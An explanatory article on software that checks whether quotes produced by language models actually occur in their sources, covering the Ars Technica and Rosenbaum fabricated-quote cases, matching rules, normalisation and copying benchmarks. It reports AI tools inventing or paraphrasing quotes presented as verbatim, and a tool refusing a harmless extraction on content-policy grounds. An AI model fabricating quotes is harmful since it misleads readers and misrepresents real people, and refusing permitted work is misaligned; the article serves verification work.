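# Checking a language model's quotes against the source text

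## What a quote check is and which errors it can find

A quote check is a program that tests whether words presented as copied from a source occur in that source. It is useful because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce quotes that nobody wrote or said. The check needs no AI, and the simplest version works like a word processor's search function. It searches the stored text for the words between the quotation marks and reports whether it found them.

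Suppose a user asks a chatbot how matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, handles code submitted by AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks on its own). The stored text is a February 2026 blog post by Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) reprints the relevant passage. The chatbot answers that the project wants a person to take responsibility for every change, and supports this with the quote "a policy requiring a human in the loop for any new code". The program searches the post for those twelve words and finds them, so the quote passes.

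If the chatbot writes "all new code" where Shambaugh wrote "any new code", a plain string search finds no match and the quote fails, although the meaning has barely changed. The search also finds no match for "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", which Ars Technica, a technology news site, printed as Shambaugh's words. A software maintainer might well write such a sentence about AI agents, but it appears nowhere in his blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. A plain string search therefore gives the same result for a one-word slip and an invented sentence. Whether a checker should accept the slip depends on its matching rule.

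In the same example, the chatbot's statement about the project's policy is the claim, which can be true or false. The quote is the text in quotation marks, and the source is the stored blog post. The citation is whatever connects the claim to the post, such as a link, a footnote or a name in the sentence. If a citation comes without a quote, a quote check has nothing to test.

### Why invented quotes read as well as real ones

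A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, which is called the context. Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The context includes the instructions, the user's question, any pasted documents, and the answer so far. With retrieval, a search program also adds relevant passages from a document collection or the web to the context before the model starts to answer.

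After an opening quotation mark, a language model keeps producing tokens that are probable in that context, and nothing requires it to copy the source. If the source is in the context, its exact wording is often the most probable continuation, but a smooth paraphrase is fairly probable too. If the source is absent, the model may still reproduce a well-known passage from its training data. Otherwise, it produces something the named person would plausibly have said on the subject. An invented quote therefore fits its surroundings about as well as a real one, and sometimes better, because real people digress and hedge while the invented sentence makes exactly the point the paragraph needed.

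Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent quotes, but it doesn't prevent a summary from being presented as a quote. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The New York Times attributed a quote to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was an AI-generated summary of his views. The summary may have been accurate, but he had not used those words.

### Five questions about an attribution

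An attribution can go wrong in several places, and it makes sense to check them in order, because asking whether a quote supports a claim is of little use until we know the quote is real.

1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Are the quoted words in it?
3. Do the words support the claim? Support here means that the quote, read alone, is enough to establish the claim.
4. Did the model rely on the passage? A model may have had its answer from training and produced a fitting quote afterwards, in which case the answer never depended on the words beside it.
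5. Are the words true, and fairly chosen? A source can be mistaken, and a faithful quote can leave out the next sentence, in which the author takes it all back.

A quote check tests whether the quoted words appear in the work. It assumes the work exists and doesn't test anything further down the list. The twelve words from Shambaugh's post would still pass if they were quoted in support of the claim that matplotlib bans AI-written code altogether, which is not the policy he describes.

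The check also needs the text of the source; a title, an abstract or a working link is not enough. In practice, this limits how much anyone can check, because many sources are books under copyright, articles behind a paywall, radio interviews without a transcript, or web pages that block automated readers.

### Invented references and invented quotes

An invented reference names a work that does not exist. An invented quote attributes made-up words to a work or a person, and both may be real. The two errors need different checks, although news reports tend to call both "hallucinations".

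A checker can catch an invented reference just by looking up its title in a catalogue, so invented references can be counted on a very large scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in the journal archive PubMed Central. Some genuine references always fail to match, because of garbled formatting or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore used the unmatched share from the years before language models came into wide use as a baseline, and counted only the excess. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, assuming the trend up to August held until December. These are a small share of all references, at 0.39 per cent on arXiv in August 2025 and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which hosts social science, law and the humanities.

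Zhao and colleagues think the true number is probably higher, because their test is lenient about everything except whether a work with the cited title exists. Their figure also doesn't measure invented quotes, since a paper that cites a real article but attributes a made-up sentence to its author would pass the test.

Checkers that look beyond a paper's title still check only its bibliographic entry. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares programs that screen reference lists, using a set of 2,526 real and faulty entries. It covers metadata (authors, title, venue, identifiers) but not claims, because checking claims requires the full text. A program that only tested whether an entry's DOI, the permanent identifier attached to a publication, led anywhere caught 21.8 per cent of the faulty entries. Such a test misses some faulty entries because they carry a genuine DOI that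 belongs to a different paper.

### The Ars Technica article

On February 13, 2026, Ars Technica published a story about Shambaugh's quarrel with an AI agent. He had rejected the agent's code submission, and a blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name. How much a human was involved is still disputed. The story attributed several statements to Shambaugh's blog. Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica had never contacted him and that the quotes "were not written by me, never existed". The site withdrew the article. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotes and restated the rule they had broken, that direct quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said", in an editor's note that 404 Media reprints in part.

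Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to fetch quotes from his blog, and that the tool made some up because the blog blocks AI scrapers and it couldn't open the page. Benj Edwards, the co-author who took responsibility, gave a different account in a statement that Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reproduces in part. He said he had first tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that was meant to extract verbatim passages from the post. The tool refused on content-policy grounds because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes him as saying that he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words" somewhere in that exchange.

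Edwards's version deserves more weight because he was describing his own steps, while Shambaugh was guessing. It is also more instructive because, if he is right, ChatGPT had the real words in its context and the article still contained different ones.

A string search would have flagged the quotes that Shambaugh disowned, whether they were paraphrases or inventions. Edwards only needed to search a single blog post, and he says he had just copied and pasted its text. The check would have taken him a minute or two.

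Shambaugh's guess matters for automatic checkers even if it was wrong about this case, because a program that fetches cited pages would have run into the same scraper block. A badly written program would then search the error page and fail every quote, including the genuine ones. A better one would report that it had no text to search, not that the quotes were missing from the text. Pages also change. A commenter on Shambaugh's post wondered whether the quotes came from an earlier version that Shambaugh had since edited. They did not, but this could happen with other quotes, and a checker would then need the version the writer used.

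### Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026, media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about how AI affects truth. About a week later, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotes in the sections the newspaper had reviewed. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing, and had said so in the acknowledgments. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) later put the number of faulty quotes at 26, even though the book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. The interview page *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026) gives the number as about 20 fabricated quotes, which some 30 people had missed. The lower number may leave out genuine but misattributed quotes.

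Rosenbaum says that dead links and false DOIs were easy to spot during editing, but "Some of the errors that read cleanly survived". He adds that AI altered some quotes while improving the prose at that stage. If so, checking a quote when an author first collects it is not enough, and somebody has to check it again in the final text.

Harbinger recommends opening every link and confirming that the exact words appear on the page, which amounts to a manual quote check. How much this would have helped Rosenbaum's editors depends on the quote, and those that The New York Times examined vary considerably.

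Two of the quotes were attributed to a real book, *How Emotions Are Made*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. She told the newspaper that they "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong". A search of the book would have shown that both were missing. Because this is a commercial book, the checker would have had to get the full text, for example as an e-book, rather than rely on a publisher's preview.

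Rosenbaum also cited *Artificial Unintelligence*, by Meredith Broussard of New York University, for words that Broussard actually said in a 2023 interview with the radio programme "Marketplace Tech". The quote fails a check against the book but passes one against the interview transcript, so a failure does not prove that anyone made the words up. Searching every available text can also mislead, because a checker that found Broussard's sentence in an online transcript and passed it would have approved a false statement about her book.

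Rosenbaum quoted Lee McIntyre, a philosopher at Boston University, in a sentence that combined two fragments. The first, "a form of ideological supremacy", was accurate, but McIntyre said he had not used the wording of the second, about displacing truth "as a societal value". A checker has to test each fragment separately, because one that stops at the first match passes the whole sentence. McIntyre also said that the ideas in the flagged quotes were "concordant with my work" and that he would probably accept the phrase without the quotation marks. The check would have been right to fail the wording, even though Rosenbaum may have described McIntyre's views fairly.

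The quote from the technology journalist Kara Swisher is the hardest of these to check with a string search. Rosenbaum quoted her as writing that an advanced language model "is like a mirror", but the newspaper's account mentions no column or book as the source. Without a named work, the search would have to cover everything Swisher has published, plus her interviews and podcasts if "wrote" was meant loosely, and finding no match would still leave room for doubt. Swisher settled the question when she was asked, replying that she "never said that". Rosenbaum says he confirmed her words with her by text message for the new edition. The quote that first drew the newspaper's attention was even harder to check, because Rosenbaum had attributed it to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. A program has no text to search for a quote like that, but it can refuse to pass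 any quote without a citation, which would have delayed both of these until somebody supplied one.

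## Deciding whether a quote matches its source

A quote check can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection is a faithful quote that fails the check, for example because the source has curly quotation marks and the quote has straight ones. A false acceptance is a quote that passes even though it was invented or its wording changes the source's meaning. A looser matching rule produces fewer false rejections but more false acceptances, so designing a checker mostly means deciding which differences between the quote and the source are safe to ignore.

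Suppose a source reads "The committee did not find that the drug reduces mortality in adults over 65," and a model quotes it without the word "not". The quote now reports the opposite finding, although the other thirteen words are intact. A plain string search would reject the quote, but several looser rules in current use would accept it.

### The steps of a check

A complete check takes the answer and the stored sources. It gives each quote a status and, where possible, a location in the source.

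```
quotes = all text between quotation marks in the answer
if quotes is empty: report NO_QUOTES
for each Q in quotes: report check(Q, the source named for Q)

function check(Q, S):
    if S is missing or unreadable:     return NO_SOURCE_TEXT
    if Q is shorter than the minimum:  return TOO_SHORT
    if S contains Q:                   return EXACT, position

    q = normalise(Q)
    s, map = normalise(S)      # map[i] = place of character i of s in S
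    if s contains q at i:              return NORMALISED, map[i]

    parts = the pieces of Q between ellipses, each normalised
    if there are 2 or more parts and s contains them in order:

return ELIDED, map[start of each part]

    w, score = the stretch of s most similar to q
    if score >= threshold:             return APPROXIMATE, map[start of w], score

    if another stored source contains Q:

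return OTHER_SOURCE, its name
    return NOT_FOUND
```

A program that finds quotes by their quotation marks can miss some and pick up text that is not a quote. Bonin's *verbatimeter* (2026), an open-source checker, recognises straight and curly double quotation marks, French guillemets and the low opening marks common in German. It does not recognise single quotation marks, which would be awkward to add because the same character serves as an apostrophe. An extractor also picks up article titles and terms in scare quotes, which then fail the check even though nobody meant them as quotes. If a model stops using quotation marks altogether, the program has nothing to check, so *verbatimeter* counts an answer without quotes as a failure when a user runs it as a gate that can block answers.

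The program should search the named source first and give a match in any other document a separate status. Otherwise it would accept a line from Meredith Broussard's radio interview as a quotation from her book. Eve's *Quote Verification*, a help page for a legal AI product, describes a check that searches all the provided case documents for each quote. A sentence from one witness's deposition could match even if the answer attributes it to a different witness. The software links each match to its place in the document, so a lawyer who follows the link can catch the mistake.

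Finding a quote in the right document doesn't show who said it, because the author may be quoting an opponent. A news story may also reprint an invented quote word for word to expose it.

Normalising means removing differences that the checker should ignore, such as capital letters or double spaces, from both texts before comparing them. This changes the positions of characters, so the program keeps a map of where each remaining character was in the original. Suppose the source contains `The **drug** works`, where the asterisks mark bold type. This is normalised to `the drug works`, and the map records that the "d" at character 5 was at character 7 in the original. The program uses the map to show the reader the original passage, including whatever normalisation removed.

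A plain search can wrongly accept a quote even when every character matches. For example, it finds "effective in older adults" inside "ineffective in older adults". Discarding any match that begins or ends in the middle of a word prevents this error.

### Exact, normalised, elided and approximate matches

S is the source and Q is the quote, both strings of characters, and N is the normalising function. A plus sign joins strings, and the strings A and B may each be empty.

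- *Exact match:* S = A + Q + B. The quote occurs in the source character for character.
- *Normalised match:* N(S) = A + N(Q) + B. The quote occurs in the source once the program has normalised both.
- *Elided match:* ellipses divide Q into parts P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ, with k at least 2, and N(S) = A₀ + N(P₁) + A₁ + N(P₂) + … + N(Pₖ) + Aₖ. The parts occur in the source in the same order, without overlapping.
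- *Approximate match:* N(S) contains a stretch W for which similarity(N(Q), W) ≥ t, where t is the threshold.

With a sensible normalising function, every exact match is also a normalised match, and every normalised match is also an approximate match with a similarity of 1. Elided matches don't fit this sequence, because the omitted passage may be several pages long, and then no single stretch of the source resembles the whole quote.

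Many checkers accept only some of these types. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts exact, normalised and elided matches in clinical answers, but not approximate ones. The altered sentence about the drug fits none of the three accepted types unless the model marks the omission with an ellipsis.

### What normalisation repairs and what it can hide

Each normalisation step prevents some false rejections, but most can also make two different statements look the same. Three terms in the table need explaining. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character, and it sometimes has several ways to represent the same letter. A ligature is a single character that stands for two joined letters, and is common in text extracted from PDFs. Markdown marks formatting with ordinary symbols, such as asterisks for bold.

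| Step | False rejections it cures | Differences in meaning it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore case | A capital letter at the start of a quote taken from mid-sentence | "US" and "us"; "Polish" and "polish" |
| Remove punctuation | A comma that house style places inside the quotation marks | "1.5 mg" becomes "15 mg"; a question becomes a statement |
| Collapse spaces | Line breaks, double spaces, non-breaking spaces | Very little if one space remains; with no spaces left, "not able" becomes "notable" |
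| Unify Unicode forms | "é" as one character in the source and as "e" plus an accent in the quote | Nothing in the narrow (canonical) form; the broad (compatibility) form turns "10²" into "102" |
| Unify quotation marks and dashes | Typographic marks in the source, keyboard marks in the quote | "a man—eating fish" becomes "a man-eating fish"; deleting dashes turns "−5" into "5" |
| Rejoin words at line ends | "mor-" on one line and "tality" on the next | "re-signed", broken at its hyphen, becomes "resigned" |
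| Expand PDF ligatures | "find" with a single character for "fi" | Nothing |
| Strip markdown | Asterisks around a bold word | Text that the author has struck out looks current; "> 65 years" at the start of a line loses its "greater than" sign |

Expanding ligatures, collapsing spaces and unifying canonical Unicode forms carry almost no risk in ordinary prose. Ignoring case is nearly as safe, since capital letters rarely change a sentence's meaning. Removing punctuation is riskier, but a checker can avoid the worst errors by keeping any full stop between two digits and any minus sign before a digit. When a line ends in a hyphen, the checker can try the word both with and without it. Always removing the hyphen would turn "well-known", split at its hyphen, into "wellknown" and cause a false rejection.

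*mu-bench* (2026) measured this trade-off in speech recognition by comparing machine transcripts with reference transcripts. Of 25,620 pairs, 20,357 differed as written. The widely used normalisation from the Whisper speech recogniser made 23.2 per cent of these match, and the benchmark's own, more thorough normalisation made 49.3 per cent match. The more thorough version also erased 12 of the 263 errors (4.6 per cent) that human raters had marked as significant. That loss may be acceptable for ranking transcription services, since the ranking didn't change when the researchers also judged every pair on the raw text. It would be harder to accept in a quote check, where each hidden error is a false statement about what someone said.

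The program must also apply the same fixed rules to both texts. *mu-bench* tested an alternative in which a language model normalised each transcript without seeing the other. In one Spanish example, the model changed "52" to the words for "five two" in one transcript but left the words for "fifty-two" unchanged in the other, so the two equivalent transcripts still differed. The method raised false alarms on 5.9 per cent of the pairs that differed as written but that people judged error-free, and it hid 8 significant errors. Fixed rules may also fail to recognise that "52" and "fifty-two" are the same number, but they treat identical strings identically, which is not guaranteed with a language model.

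### Ellipses, brackets and very short quotes

A checker has to allow ellipses, or it will reject many honest quotes. But the rule for elided matches only requires the quoted parts to appear in the source in the right order, so a quote can pass even when the omitted words change its meaning. For example, "The committee did … find that the drug reduces mortality in adults over 65" passes even if the omitted word is "not".

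The map of positions shows where the first part of the quote ends and the next begins, so the program can easily print the omitted text beside the quote. Here it would print the single word "not". The program can also limit the length of the gap, so that a quote can't join the start of chapter one to the end of chapter twelve.

A checker should test every part of a quote, however short. Zhang and colleagues ignore fragments of fewer than ten characters, and a rule like this would miss an invented "did not" between two ellipses. A minimum length makes some sense because a fragment like "did not" occurs in almost any long document. But a program can search for a short fragment only in the source text between the matches for the fragments on either side, where a chance match is much less likely.

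Square brackets mark words that the quoting writer has added or substituted. There are three common uses, and each needs its own treatment:

- In "[T]he committee", the brackets mark a change of case, so the program can simply delete them.
- In "[sic]", the bracketed word is a comment on an error in the source, and the program can delete the whole insertion.
- In "[the treatment] reduces mortality", the bracketed words may replace a pronoun or a name. The program has to treat them as a gap of limited length and match the text on either side.

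The check doesn't cover words substituted in brackets. If a writer changes "it reduces mortality" to "[the vaccine] reduces mortality" when "it" meant the drug, the quote passes the check but is wrong. Software can display the original words next to the replacement, but someone has to decide whether they refer to the same thing.

Very short quotes are a problem even without an ellipsis, because finding one in the source proves little. Eve doesn't check quotes of fewer than 20 characters, because they may fit several places. *verbatimeter* fails any quote of fewer than three words and advises developers to have the model quote at least three. Skipping short quotes can exempt some of the strongest statements in a text. For example, Kara Swisher's reply to the quote Rosenbaum attributed to her, "never said that", is 15 characters long. Failing every short quote rejects correct ones. A separate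 status, such as TOO_SHORT in the pseudocode, at least avoids reporting an unchecked quote as either confirmed or false.

### Similarity scores and the missing "not"

Approximate matching exists for the differences that no list of normalisation steps anticipates. Most programs measure closeness by edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. To convert this into a score, *SFT-TA* (2025), which compares model-written themes with human-written ones, divides the distance by the length of the longer string:

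similarity(Q, W) = 1 − distance(Q, W) / max(length of Q, length of W)

The sentence about the drug is 77 characters long, counting spaces and the full stop. Deleting "not" and the space after it removes 4 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/77, or 94.8 per cent. A checker with a 90 per cent threshold passes the altered quote.

Raising the threshold only partly helps, because the score measures how much of the text has changed and a negation takes up very little of it. At 95 per cent this quote narrowly fails, but the same omission passes in any sentence of 80 characters or more. At 99 per cent it passes in any quote of at least 400 characters, which is a short paragraph.

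Harmless differences can also lower the score more than harmful ones. The stored source might come from a scan in which the software twice misread "m" as "rn" and put a stray space into "find": "The cornmittee did not f ind that the drug reduces rnortality in adults over 65." An exact quote of the printed sentence is 5 edits away from this 80-character text, so it scores 93.8 per cent. The altered quote scored 94.8 per cent against a clean copy, so any single threshold that accepts the exact quote also accepts the altered one.

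Comparing words instead of characters does not remove the problem. By default, *verbatimeter* counts a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least three consecutive words from the source. In the altered sentence, "The committee did" is such a run, and the ten words from "find" to "65" form another. Under the rule in the tool's documentation, every word therefore counts as copied and the quote passes. Raising the minimum run to four words would catch this omission, but not one with at least four copied words on each side. Word-run matching works well for measuring how much of a text comes from a source, and similar methods can search a model's whole training corpus. A quote check needs a single run that covers the entire quote, which amounts to requiring a normalised match.

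The most permissive rule here is the one in *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system in which language models judge whether a paper's claimed contributions are new. To verify a quote from an earlier paper, the program tests it in pieces of at least 20 characters, called anchors. An anchor counts as found if at least 60 per cent of its words match. The program then computes a confidence score, and the quote passes if the score exceeds 0.6:

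confidence = 0.7 × (average coverage of the anchors found) + 0.3 × (share of anchors found)

The average coverage leaves out anchors the program did not find. Suppose a quote has five anchors, and a model copied one perfectly and invented the other four. The average coverage is 1 and the share of anchors found is 0.2, so the confidence is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76, and the quote passes. Such a formula lets through quotes like the half-genuine sentence attributed to Lee McIntyre in Rosenbaum's book.

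*OpenNovelty* has one effective safeguard, which halves the confidence if consecutive anchors are more than about 300 words apart in the source. This caps the confidence at 0.5, so a quote assembled from distant passages always fails. A quote with one genuine phrase and a lot of invented text around it doesn't trigger this rule.

Some researchers don't require similar wording. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) first searches a transcript for the quoted string. If that is not enough, it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and requires a similarity of 0.80. Human coders decide the inconclusive cases. An embedding comparison may show that a remark has some basis in the transcript, but it can't show that the remark is a quote, because a good paraphrase should also have a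 similar embedding. The AI summary that The New York Times printed as Pierre Poilievre's words might well pass. A sentence and its negation also tend to have similar embeddings, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

Most of these systems try strict rules before loose ones, which is sensible but gives less protection against invented quotes than it seems to. The program in *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (2026) identifies recited verses among the 6,236 verses of the Quran. It looks first for a verse that contains all the words, then for one with words from the same roots, then for one with at least 60 per cent of the words. If these all fail, it accepts a verse with a character similarity of at least 0.45. The developers chose these thresholds by inspection, and moving the last one anywhere between 0.25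 and 0.55 did not change accuracy on their tests, because the program rarely depended on it. Invented quotes, however, rarely satisfy the strict rules, so whether they pass usually depends on the thresholds of the looser ones.

It is safer to use an approximate match only to find the right passage, and then to compare the wording more closely before deciding whether the quote is accurate. Eve gives such quotes a yellow "partial match" label, a link, and an instruction to verify the passage themselves for users. A program can reduce this work by aligning the two texts word by word and flagging any difference that involves a number or a negation. In the scanned sentence, the differences would be "cornmittee", "f ind" and "rnortality", and in the altered quote the difference would be "not". A person still has to check the remaining differences, because no list of words to flag will ever be complete.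 Replacing "reduces" with "increases" or "adults" with "children" distorts a quote just as much.

### When the stored text is wrong

A quote check relies on the stored text being accurate, but scans and automatic transcripts often aren't. Like many checkers, *verbatimeter* uses text that other software has extracted from PDFs and web pages, so extraction errors show up as failed quotes. A page header in the middle of a sentence is enough to break an otherwise perfect match.

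*TimeStampEval* (2025) describes the difficulty of matching quotes from the US Congressional Record to automatic transcripts of speech. The transcription software may treat the full stop in "Mr." as the end of a sentence, and it makes mistakes with legal vocabulary. The official record and the transcript also differ slightly in wording. Developers can add a rule for each discrepancy, such as replacing "U.S." with "United States", but the list soon becomes too long to maintain. Language models also sometimes alter a passage slightly even when the prompt asks for a verbatim copy. When a quote fails an exact match, developers therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether the error is in the quote or the transcript.

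Such material requires some approximate matching, but it matters whether the program applies the tolerance to each word or to the whole sentence. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) allows each word to differ from the reference by up to a fifth of its length, which is stricter than allowing a 20 per cent difference across a whole sentence. A word-by-word rule would catch a dropped "not", because an entire word would be missing, and a change from "2019" to "2018", because one character in four is over the limit. Longer words can contain more errors and still pass, however. The rule would accept "hypotension" (low blood pressure) as a match for "hypertension" (high blood pressure), because the two words are 2 edits apart, or 17 per cent of the longer word.

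The Latin study set its threshold at one fifth partly because most models' scores rose steeply up to that point. Some scores kept rising beyond it, but the study stopped there because a looser rule might have accepted real mistakes as well as scanning noise. Loosening the rule can never lower the pass rate, so the pass rate can't show where to stop. To find that point, someone has to read a sample of quotes, decide which are faithful, and count the false rejections and false acceptances at each threshold.

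Getting a better copy of the source is often easier than finding a better threshold. If a publisher offers an article as both a web page and a scanned PDF, checking quotes against the web page avoids most of these errors, provided the two versions have the same wording.

### TenetBench and the effect of the rule on the pass rate

An experiment in *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. The benchmark tests whether language models will help professionals such as notaries and auditors breach their codes of ethics. A separate language model, the judge, decides whether each answer conflicts with a particular clause. When the judge finds that an answer violates a prohibition, it has to cite a fragment of that answer as evidence. The source in this quote check is therefore the answer, which the judge had in its context.

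The researchers checked 1,343 such fragments. They had decided in advance to count only verbatim matches, with a target of 95 per cent. Only 837 fragments (62.3 per cent) matched. Another 288 failed only because the judge had left out the answer's markdown symbols. The judge had shortened or reordered 133 fragments, and the other 85 did not appear in the answer at all.

| What the rule accepts | Fragments that pass | Pass rate |
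|---|---|---|
| Verbatim fragments only | 837 | 62.3% |
| Also fragments that differ only in markdown | 1,125 | 83.8% |
| Also shortened or reordered fragments | 1,258 | 93.7% |

The judge's output is the same in every row. Of the 506 fragments that failed the verbatim rule, only 85, about one in six, were absent from the answer. Anyone who saw only the first figure might wrongly conclude that the judge invents more than a third of its evidence. In the released data, which contains 1,120 of the fragments tested, the pass rate ranges from 62.7 per cent under the verbatim rule to 95.1 per cent under the most generous one, so whether the judge meets the target depends on the rule. Anichkov and colleagues were right to report both figures and list the check as not met under the rule they had declared.

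These counts also give a rough range for how often the verbatim rule rejects faithful fragments, assuming that all the verbatim fragments and all those that differ only in markdown are faithful. If the 133 shortened or reordered fragments all changed the meaning, the rule falsely rejected 288 of 1,125 faithful fragments, or 25.6 per cent. If all 133 kept the meaning, it falsely rejected 421 of 1,258, or 33.5 per cent.

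The most generous rule has the opposite weakness, since it may accept fragments that change the meaning. It made no false acceptances if all 133 fragments were harmless, but accepted 133 of 218 bad fragments (61 per cent) if they all changed the meaning. The pass rate is 93.7 per cent in both cases. Real cases probably lie in between, since shortening a sentence may remove an unimportant adverb or the word "not".

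83.8 per cent is the most informative of the three figures. Markdown symbols rarely affect the meaning of a sentence, so ignoring them does little harm, but someone has to read the shortened and reordered fragments before counting them as correct.

A verbatim rate, the share of a model's quotes that pass the check, therefore means little unless the reader knows the matching rule. It also depends on which quotes are counted. Suppose an answer contains eight long quotes that match their sources and two genuine quotes of two short words each. A checker that skips short quotes, as Eve does, reports that eight out of eight passed. A checker that fails them, as *verbatimeter* does, reports eight out of ten. Counting a quote as a failure because the program couldn't open its source also lowers the rate, even if the model copied every word correctly. Two verbatim rates are comparable only if the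 checkers used the same match types, threshold and minimum length, and treated unavailable sources the same way.

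## Getting a model to write quotes that match

A language model copies a passage one token at a time and can make an error at any token. Under an exact matching rule, a single wrong token fails the whole quote, so longer quotes are more likely to fail. If the model copies each token correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, a quote of n tokens matches with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.999, or one error per thousand tokens on average, a 50-token quote (roughly two sentences) matches about 95 per cent of the time and a 500-token quote about 61 per cent.

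### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but each token a model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. After replacing one word, a model may start paraphrasing, or lose its place and skip a paragraph. Errors then cluster in fewer quotes, so more quotes are perfect than the formula predicts for the same average error rate.

Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, asked 11 open models to copy lists of 28-digit decimal numbers into Python code. They then searched the code for each number, which amounts to an exact quote check on digits. DeepSeek-R1 70B reproduced 97.38 per cent of the numbers in lists of 100. It copied 94.5 per cent of the lists perfectly, whereas independent errors would have left only about 7 per cent perfect. The other lists were missing almost half their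 numbers on average. Llama 3.3 70B reproduced 99.67 per cent of the numbers and copied 66.5 per cent of the lists perfectly, much closer to the 72 per cent expected from independent errors.

The formula also assumes that q stays the same however long the text is, but the models did much worse on longer lists. Across all 11 models, 44 per cent of the 100-number lists were perfect with one prompt and 39 per cent with another. At 300 and 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. The model gpt-oss-20b reproduced 99.85 per cent of the numbers in the shorter lists. If its accuracy had stayed the same, about 64 per cent of its 300-number lists would have been perfect. Nearly half of all runs at 300 numbers contained none of the numbers. Part of the drop may come from a limit on output length, since the best run at 500 numbers stopped at 271, but Haque and colleagues did not have the output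 lengths to confirm this.

A hundred such numbers come to 2,800 digits, which is far longer than most quotes, and digits are unusually hard to copy because one digit doesn't help predict the next. In prose, grammar and meaning narrow the choice of the next word. This helps the model copy predictable wording, but it makes errors more likely when the source contains a typo or an odd phrase, because the more usual wording is also a likely continuation.

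*Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in prose. Three small models had to reproduce essays word for word while adding tags around each claim and premise. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), GPT-2-XL altered 0.23 per cent of the tokens and OPT-6.7B altered 0.89 per cent. By the formula, GPT-2-XL's rate would leave 89 per cent of 50-token passages perfect. The models changed word endings and spellings, substituted synonyms, and inserted or dropped words. But more than half of the altered tokens fell into a catch-all category that includes loops in which a model repeats itself, so these errors clustered too. Llama-3 8B altered between 7 and 8 per cent, mostly through failures of this sort and badly formed tags.

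The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token, almost to zero. This reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. A low temperature prevents errors that come from picking a less likely token, but it can't help when the wrong token is the most likely one.

Other settings can do harm. Elguendouze and colleagues traced some of the loops to an option that stops a model from repeating phrases. That option is poorly suited to quoting, which requires the model to repeat phrases from the source.

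### Why repetition is hard to copy

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, often copy text by finding an earlier place in the context where the last few tokens also occur and predicting the token that followed them there. This works well when those tokens occur only once in the source. If a contract says "The tenant shall not alter the kitchen" and later "The tenant shall not alter the garden", the words "shall not alter the" match both clauses, and the model has to use something else to track which clause it is copying.

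*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly. On strings made of long runs of the same letter, they sometimes stopped early, continued far past the end, or returned nothing. Qwen3.5 returned nothing in 69 of 250 trials in which every letter was the same and in 43 of 250 trials with several long runs, but never with random letters.

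The near-perfect copies of random strings are the more useful result for quoting, because few quotes look like 300 identical letters. Tables, legal boilerplate and song refrains do pose some of the same difficulty, though. The longest random strings have about as many characters as Haque and colleagues' 100-number lists, which many of their open models never copied perfectly. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

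Guo and colleagues also found evidence that the problem lies in how a network represents position. They trained small transformers from scratch on strings of up to 2,000 letters. A six-layer network using RoPE, a common way of encoding position, copied 97 per cent of random strings near that length, but only 26 per cent of strings with a single repeated letter. A two-layer network with a different encoding copied every string up to 2,000 letters. It recorded how far each letter was from a marker at the start, using four counters that wrap around after 5, 7, 11 and 13 steps. The counters' combined values first repeat after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps, and the network's accuracy on random strings collapsed just past that length.

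### Asking for quotes in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. The simplest improvement is to ask the model to put each quote between markers that appear nowhere else in the answer, and to name the quote's source. A checker can then find the quotes without relying on quotation marks and search the named source for each one.

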